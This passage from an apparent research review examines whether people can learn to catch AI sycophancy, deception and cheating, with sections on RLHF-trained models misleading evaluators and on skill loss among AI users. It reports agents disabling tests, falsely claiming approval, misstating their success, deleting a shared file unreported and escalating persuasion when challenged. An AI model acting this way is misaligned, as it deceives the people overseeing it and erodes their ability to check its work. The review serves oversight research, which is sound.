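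Warnings can work well against other kinds of influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. A short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%.

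The results probably differ because this chatbot almost always argued against the participant's initial view. The warning gave people a reason to resist a conclusion they already disliked. To heed a warning about sycophancy, people have to doubt a conclusion they like, which takes more effort and offers less reward. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their topics and the wording of the warnings, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could give the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for their view and to people whose chatbot argues against it.

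### Prompting for less agreement

People can also try to get less sycophantic answers from the model, but this is a different skill from detecting sycophancy. A lawyer who phrases questions neutrally may get more balanced answers but be no better at recognising a flattering one. Knowing how to phrase questions neutrally also doesn't help an overseer who reads a report that a colleague produced with a leading prompt.

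In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much the phrasing of a prompt affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten matching statements. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta", along with versions that expressed a belief or a firm conviction. Three language models responded to all the questions and statements, and two AI graders scored each response for sycophancy.

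Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Among the statements, sycophancy rose with the user's apparent certainty, and "I believe" produced more of it than "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another received only the question.

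Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring. The graders looked for behaviour such as excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. None of the questions had a clear right answer, so lower scores don't show that the answers were more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its summary of the study that the prompts were artificial and each conversation lasted only one turn.

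Phrasing also affects sycophancy on questions that have a right answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on factual questions accompanied by a correct or incorrect opinion, worded in 21 ways. Models followed the opinion most readily when the user presented it as shared with the model, as in "we think", and least when the user attributed it to another AI. A reviewer who wants criticism of a draft should therefore avoid "we", which is easy to slip into after a long session with a chatbot.

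Simply telling the model to be honest is less dependable. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, telling the model not to be sycophantic helped somewhat, but *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which tested six models, found that such an instruction can increase sycophancy. Longer instructions may work better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the model ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% without the instruction.

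In two experiments with about 400 people in total, participants found this more accurate version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary model. People who learn to prompt for criticism may therefore stop doing it, particularly if they judge a chatbot by how helpful it feels.

### Training people to prompt differently

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether a short lesson in prompting changes what people get from a model. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They made their own ranking first, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. Each person did two tasks before the lesson and two after it.

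All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to notice when a model is agreeing with them, leave their assumptions out of a prompt, and ask for criticism and evidence.

Before any effect of training, the model's advice depended heavily on the person's initial ranking, and people with worse rankings got worse advice. Their lists contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts' ranking didn't support, and the more of these a list had, the more the model's recommendations had too. The model may have had no tendency to please and only reused what was already in the conversation, as Koyuturk and colleagues point out, but the effect on the user is much the same.

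After people received the sycophancy training, the model became much less likely to repeat their wrong items in the exact positions they had chosen. The odds of this fell by about three quarters compared with the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the model was no less likely to include the wrong items somewhere in its recommendations, and people's final rankings didn't improve significantly.

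The training therefore changed the form of the errors more than their number. People may even find an error in a new position harder to recognise as their own, because the model's answer looks independent. The groups also differed on one measure of improvement before the training. The model's ordering of the wrong items matched people's own ordering more closely in the sycophancy group, so some of the later drop may be a return to normal.

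The experiment provides little evidence about detection, because it measured what the model recommended and how people ranked the items, not whether people could tell when the model was copying them. It also can't show the warning video's effect, since both groups saw it.

### Using prompts to detect sycophancy

Users can test for sycophancy by prompting the model from both sides of a question. Suppose a manager prefers supplier A. The manager writes "I think A's offer is better" in one conversation and "I think B's offer is better" in a new one with the same documents. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is no evidence that either offer is better. If it recommends A both times, the manager's opinion probably isn't determining the answer, although the answer may still be wrong for another reason.

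Researchers test models in a similar way. One benchmark that Naveed and Fain used describes the same conflict from each person's side and counts how often the model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

Some users have worked out their own tests for sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from a forum about ChatGPT. Many users looked for extravagant praise. People also described submitting ideas they knew were bad, pretending to be somebody else, comparing several sources, and watching for answers that changed with the wording of the question.

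Praise is the least reliable of these signs because a model can endorse a mistake without praising the user, and can call a question excellent before giving a sound answer. Submitting a bad idea, like planting an error in one's own work, is a better test because the user already knows what the answer should be. The Reddit study shows which methods people say they use, but not how often those methods work. People who complain about flattery online are also probably more alert to it than most.

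### Slanted advice can still be useful

Sycophantic advice often contains useful information, which people would miss if they were trained to distrust every answer that agrees with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems, such as dividing money between investments or estimating a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

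The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. But talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. It also brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to drive them further apart.

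The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, apparently because sycophancy made its advice less valuable, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

This can be reconciled with the debugging experiment. Bo and colleagues showed that a sycophantic chatbot was worse than a corrective one, but they had no group that worked without a chatbot, so they couldn't show that it was worse than no help. Their sycophantic chatbot also endorsed specific misconceptions, whereas an ordinary one gives some arguments against the user's view. Finally, people whose first idea was badly wrong could still have been seriously harmed despite an average gain across 30 problems.

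Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, and in the debugging experiment sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users. Practice may teach people to discount agreement even if they can't identify sycophancy, but people who choose to use AI often may differ in other ways.

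### Inoculation by experience

If experience does teach people to discount flattery, a course could provide that experience deliberately. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes this, drawing on the inoculation theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. According to the theory, exposure to a weak form of a persuasive attack helps people resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

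In Komissarov's version, learners are impressed by AI at first and trust it too much. Then a failure, such as an invented reference or unearned praise, affects their own work. From this they learn to decide case by case whether to accept an answer, check it, or take it to an expert. Komissarov argues that a warning can't replace experiencing the failure, and practice with planted errors suggests the same.

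The evidence for the proposal is a case study of one online course, taught with an AI voice agent as co-instructor. Komissarov reports that students at first accepted AI output uncritically, became frustrated after it failed them, and eventually trusted it for some tasks and checked it for others. These are a teacher's informal observations. They show that such a course can be run and that its teacher saw the hoped-for change, but there was no test of whether students could recognise sycophancy. There was also no comparison group, so students might have changed in the same way after using AI for a few months without the course. Komissarov describes the approach as empirically untested for AI.

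Evidence from other fields transfers less easily to sycophancy than to misinformation. Komissarov cites an inoculation campaign that showed short videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, after which viewers were better at identifying manipulative content. But inoculation traditionally protects an opinion from outside attack, whereas sycophancy supports an opinion the person already holds. Komissarov acknowledges the difference and says the aim is to build a new skill. Decades of research on protecting opinions are therefore harder to count as evidence for this approach.

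Sycophancy also rarely produces the unpleasant surprise that the method depends on. Anyone who looks up an invented reference will discover the error, but someone whose mediocre business plan wins lavish praise may never learn that the praise was empty. A teacher would have to arrange that discovery. Trainees could answer questions with known answers, discuss their answers with a chatbot that sometimes agrees whether or not they are right and sometimes judges independently, and then see which of its endorsements were deserved. Some of their initial answers should be right, so that they don't learn to treat all agreement as flattery.

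Trainees could also exchange transcripts before they see the results. If sycophancy is easier to notice in somebody else's conversation, each trainee would learn what it looks like there before having to find it in their own.

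## Learning to recognise deception

Sycophantic output confirms something the reviewer already believed. A model can also give people a new false belief, and how hard this is to notice depends on where the error came from.

Some errors are chance mistakes. A model adds up a column wrongly or mixes up two drugs, and would have done so whether or not anyone was going to check. Other errors are shaped by training. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and errors that people notice lower that approval, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones that look right.

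The hardest case is concealment, where a model hides something on purpose. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. The practical problem for a reviewer is that the agent's report left out a relevant fact that was in its reasoning. The reviewer doesn't have to settle the dispute over whether a language model can intend anything.

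Reviewers who have experience with chance mistakes learn to look for slips, such as an argument that contradicts itself. Slips are a useful sign of error only while wrong answers contain them more often than right ones do. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, its right answers never contain a visible slip, and 60% of its wrong answers do. An answer without a visible slip is then right 85% of the time. If the model's training cuts the share of wrong answers with a visible slip to 10%, an answer without one is right only 72% of the time. Such an answer looks the same to the reviewer in both cases, so it doesn't reveal that the sign has stopped working.

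### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model until it scores well on those predictions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes and the full text to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know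 whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task | Change in share approved | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

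After RLHF, the models were hardly more correct. The evaluators became more trusting, but they also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) fell. In the programming task, they approved 14.3 percentage points more programs and misjudged 14.4 points more. About as many programs were correct as before, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong ones. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

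After RLHF, the wrong outputs no longer contained the slips that evaluators relied on. Before the training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. It also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a reader who looks up the quotation.

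RLHF also made wrong programs harder to catch. In a pilot, evaluators had checked programs mostly with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on testing.

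### How much of this was ordinary training

Wen and colleagues presented the result as a side effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that serious bugs may explain much of the result.

In the reading task, the training software had cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. This left the model too little text to work out the answers to most questions. The reward model had no access to the texts, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

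They then supplied the full text, switched to a model that could read it, and had that model reason step by step. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell a good deal, yet the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have mattered too, although in their summary they attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text.

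They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models, particularly since the models were tiny by current standards. But the critique doesn't invalidate the human results, which matter more for training overseers. Experienced readers and programmers accepted many more wrong answers once the models argued well for them, regardless of how the models came to do so.

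### Explanations that mislead

An AI's false verdict is more convincing when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

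The final version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports only the headlines, with 589 people and 11,780 ratings. The main results are the same in both versions. Leaving out the trivia may have been wise, because one example in the earlier version treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

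A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has less room to move when an honest explanation agrees than when a deceptive one disagrees.

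Careful thinking did not reliably protect people from deception. Danry and colleagues gave participants three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Scores made no significant difference to how far the AI's wrong verdicts swayed people, with or without an explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

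Explanations were somewhat less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help them resist deception, though they did not test this.

There is little evidence that readers spotted the bad logic. If they had, deceptive explanations should also have done less damage to belief in true headlines. Instead, the estimated damage was 0.31 points greater, though this could be chance. Perhaps a muddled explanation makes any headline seem less believable. Checking the logic also can't expose a valid argument that starts from an invented fact.

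### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Some consultants in the BCG experiment did this when GPT-4 recommended the wrong clothing brand. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that GPT-4 responded to challenges by intensifying its arguments instead of reconsidering them, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for.

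Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Stackpole reports 244 consultants, while an MIT Sloan article mentions 72 people and 4,339 prompts. In the original experiment, 244 consultants had access to GPT-4 for this case, so the 72 are probably those who questioned its answers. The prompts probably came from all 244, at about 18 each, since 72 people would have needed to write 60 each in roughly half an hour.

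Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. He is right that newer models may behave differently. His second objection is weaker, because the researchers built the case around a particular answer and most consultants without AI found it.

A bigger limitation is that no one can tell from the logs whether GPT-4 would have argued just as hard for a right answer. Persistence is poor evidence that a model is right, because GPT-4 defended a bad recommendation and a good adviser would also defend a sound one.

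A model backing down when challenged isn't reliable evidence of an error either, since sycophantic models abandon right answers under pressure. Reviewers therefore learn little from whether a model holds its ground. A consultant would have done better to ask which interview supported the recommendation, and then read that interview.

### How often current agents cheat

Agents can mislead reviewers about their own actions as well as about facts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore a poor check.

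The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and shows how much models differ. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of this example and several of the figures below.

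| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large gaps are real and appear even between models from the same company.

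No single level of suspicion suits all of these models. For reviewer B, a miss is still ten times as harmful as a needless rejection. If 0.8% of runs involve cheating, B catches only about a third of those runs even with the best criterion. If 62.8% do, B should catch nearly all the cheating but would also reject about 70% of the honest work, so the employer should probably change the model instead.

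These rates measure cheating, which isn't always deception, because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and openly report it. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. About 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions contained severe misrepresentation of success. That is rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting it, but a team that runs a thousand sessions a month would have about 20 cases.

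The signs of cheating can change too. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and spelled out what was forbidden, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online towards probing the test system. A reviewer who had learned to scan the record for web searches would have missed a larger share of it.

### Teaching people to spot lies

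Psychologists have tested for decades whether people can detect each other's lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of more than 24,000 people who judged statements without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They leaned towards believing what they heard, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.80 for reviewer A.

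Training makes people somewhat better at detecting deception. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised overall accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained people were better at recognising lies and no worse at recognising truths. This suggests they gained some skill and didn't only become more suspicious.

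The largest gains came from teaching people to examine what a speaker said. Training in body language or tone of voice helped less. But examining what is said may not work as well on AI. Human liars have to invent details and keep their story straight, so a thin or inconsistent account can give them away. A language model can write a page of consistent detail about an invented event as easily as about a real one.

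Even lies written by people may have no reliable signs. In *What If Deception Cannot Be Detected?* (2025), Aswathy Velutharambath, Kai Sassenberg and Roman Klinger collected arguments in German and English from people who either believed what they were arguing or didn't. The linguistic cues that earlier research had linked to deception were almost unrelated to whether the writer was sincere. Some cues worked weakly in other collections of text, but they differed from one collection to the next. Language models classified the new texts about as accurately as chance.

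That study is about people, so it can't show that AI deception leaves no trace in the wording. But a course on the "tone" of a deceptive model would need a stable sign to teach, and so far there is little reason to think one exists. If someone found one, developers would tend to remove it when they trained models on the approval of reviewers who knew about it.

### Evidence the model didn't produce

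People can catch an error by checking claims against independent evidence, even if they don't know what caused it. A wrong dose conflicts with the patient's chart whether the model made a mistake, learned to sound confident or hid something.

Reviewers have to check a model's claims against evidence that the model can't alter. Some of the coding agents in the 8,600 sessions falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A reviewer can expose this by looking for the approval in the review system, but not by reading the claim more closely. A test result is poor evidence if the agent could have edited the test.

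Checks also need to be hard to predict. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were right to run the code themselves, but they tended to write the simple tests that training had prepared the model to pass. Testing one very large number or an unusual piece of text might have been more useful than running three more simple tests. In the reading task, a reviewer who found a quotation in the text still had to read the paragraphs around it.

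Checking a claim against independent evidence is slower than judging the model's tone, and sometimes no such evidence exists. A reviewer who can't check an important claim should treat it as unverified, however well the model explains it.

### Training that nobody has tested

No published study appears to train people to detect deception by AI and then measure whether they improve. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators warm-up examples, but only to teach them the interface. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier system that helped people recognise flawed logic by presenting information as questions, but that was a feature of the display, not training. The case for teaching people to check claims therefore rests on evidence about what fools reviewers, and nobody has shown that a course would prevent this.

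An instructor could build a practice exercise by telling a model to defend wrong answers as convincingly as possible, then mixing them with equally polished right answers. But deception made to order may differ from the kind that arises as a model is trained. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code, but on the models from the RLHF experiment the detector did little better than chance.

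People might have the same trouble. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, practice improved only the kind of checking that trainees had practised. A trial should therefore test people on deceptive output from a model they hadn't seen in training, including records of agents that cheated without being told to. It could compare people who learned supposed signs of deception, people who learned to trace claims to independent evidence, and people who only practised for the same amount of time. If the group that learned the signs did well on the training model but badly on the new one, employers would know to stop teaching those signs.

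## Whether checking skill declines as AI use grows

Using a model every day could undo what people have learned about checking its work. They might lose the domain skill that checking depends on, as when a radiologist gets worse at reading scans. They might keep the skill but fall out of the habit of checking. Or they might come to trust AI too much as they get better at using it.

People often use "deskilling" for three problems that need different remedies. A radiologist who has lost the skill of reading scans needs practice. One who can still read them but no longer bothers needs a reason to check them, and one who overrates the software needs to see it make mistakes.

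### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks anything in the video that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres for three months before and three months after AI software was introduced. The software was then used only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did many examinations without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

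| Period | Colonoscopies | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

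The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it arrived, though the difference could be chance. This is puzzling because Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If these doctors had only got worse at working alone, they should have beaten their old rate when using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had also come to depend on it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

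The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for what they knew about the patients, but the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of them. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

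The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found six cancers before AI and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real loss of skill, but they don't show one.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, it may reflect a change in habit rather than "deskilling". The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and it would be surprising if three months had erased much of their skill. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance, according to Rogelberg (2025). A doctor could presumably reverse a change in habit much faster than a loss of skill.

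### Later colonoscopy studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm wide (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) across 5,013 colonoscopies.

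| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues report that they observed neither learning nor deskilling, but their data don't rule out either. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study remains possible.

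The two studies may also both be right. When the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once people stop using the software, which again makes it look more like a habit than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. And the Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so doctors could have started to miss those without affecting the result.

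A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, performance in examinations without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, which is generous because the data came from one centre, the software's developers were among the researchers, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

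More worryingly, a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Its full title states as fact that AI reduces cancer detection, which is too strong a claim for a study that did not randomly assign patients to AI.

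*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori themselves describe it as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about the study. The result is a good reason to test doctors' unaided skill, but it does not reliably measure how much skill they lose.

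### Programmers who learned with AI

The endoscopists already had the skill that AI might have eroded, but people who start using AI while they are still learning a skill may never acquire it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code, with or without an AI assistant. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The assistant, GPT-4o, could write a correct solution to either task.

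The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. A plausible cause is that programmers using AI got less practice at working out what had gone wrong. The typical programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material that the quiz later covered.

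People used the assistant in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns by watching recordings of their screens.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
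| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the last row is relevant to training overseers. These four people relied on the assistant to do a lot of checking for them, and they learned the least.

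The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in one respect, because the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could. A programmer who had to maintain the code for years would have more reason to understand it. The experiment may also understate the harm, because current coding agents do far more of the work than a 2024 chatbot did, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using them. The quiz didn't ask anyone to review AI-written code. Debugging is close to what an overseer of a coding agent does, but people could do badly on a quiz about Trio and still notice that a program gives the wrong output.

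### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Nobody in that experiment lost a skill, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. An employer can detect when a doctor has become rusty by comparing her results with her earlier ones, and some practice may bring the skill back. But if someone never learned the skill, their scores could stay flat for years and look reassuring, and they would need to be taught it from the start rather than given a refresher course.

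A study can easily miss AI's effect on skill. The Norwegian trainees were no worse after using AI than before, but about 17 months had passed, and trainees would normally be expected to improve in that time. Without a comparison group that learned without AI, nobody can tell whether the software slowed their progress.

Most people who now review AI output in a profession learned that profession without AI. Their successors may reach the same job without having written many contracts or debugged many programs themselves, so studies of today's experts are weak evidence of how well future experts will catch AI errors.

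### Approving more and interrupting more

Evidence about the habit of checking comes mainly from Anthropic's records of Claude Code, its coding agent. For a long time, the agent asked by default for permission before actions such as running a command, but users could let it act without asking and interrupt it if needed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

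Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

The same figures could also mean that experienced users have stopped looking at most of what the agent does. They may interrupt more because they give it harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns and the user interrupts 5 of those, while an experienced user's agent goes wrong in 30 of 100 turns and the user interrupts 9 of those. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches only 30% of the errors, compared with the new user's 50%.

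The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the sceptical reading, with a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, so both readings are defensible. The figures come from usage logs, which can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

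The trend may not reflect a change in individual users, because people who dislike the agent tend to leave before their 750th session, and those who remain may have trusted it more from the start. Some users may also just have taken a while to find the setting.

### What approval prompts catch

People lose little by giving up step-by-step approval if it rarely catches anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task with a clearly dangerous command planted in one of the permission prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

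Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct sign in Anthropic's data of a checking habit weakening, and it appeared within one session rather than over months of use. Some of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since they may have been the people who clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting a task, so they evidently still read some of what it shows them. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught errors.

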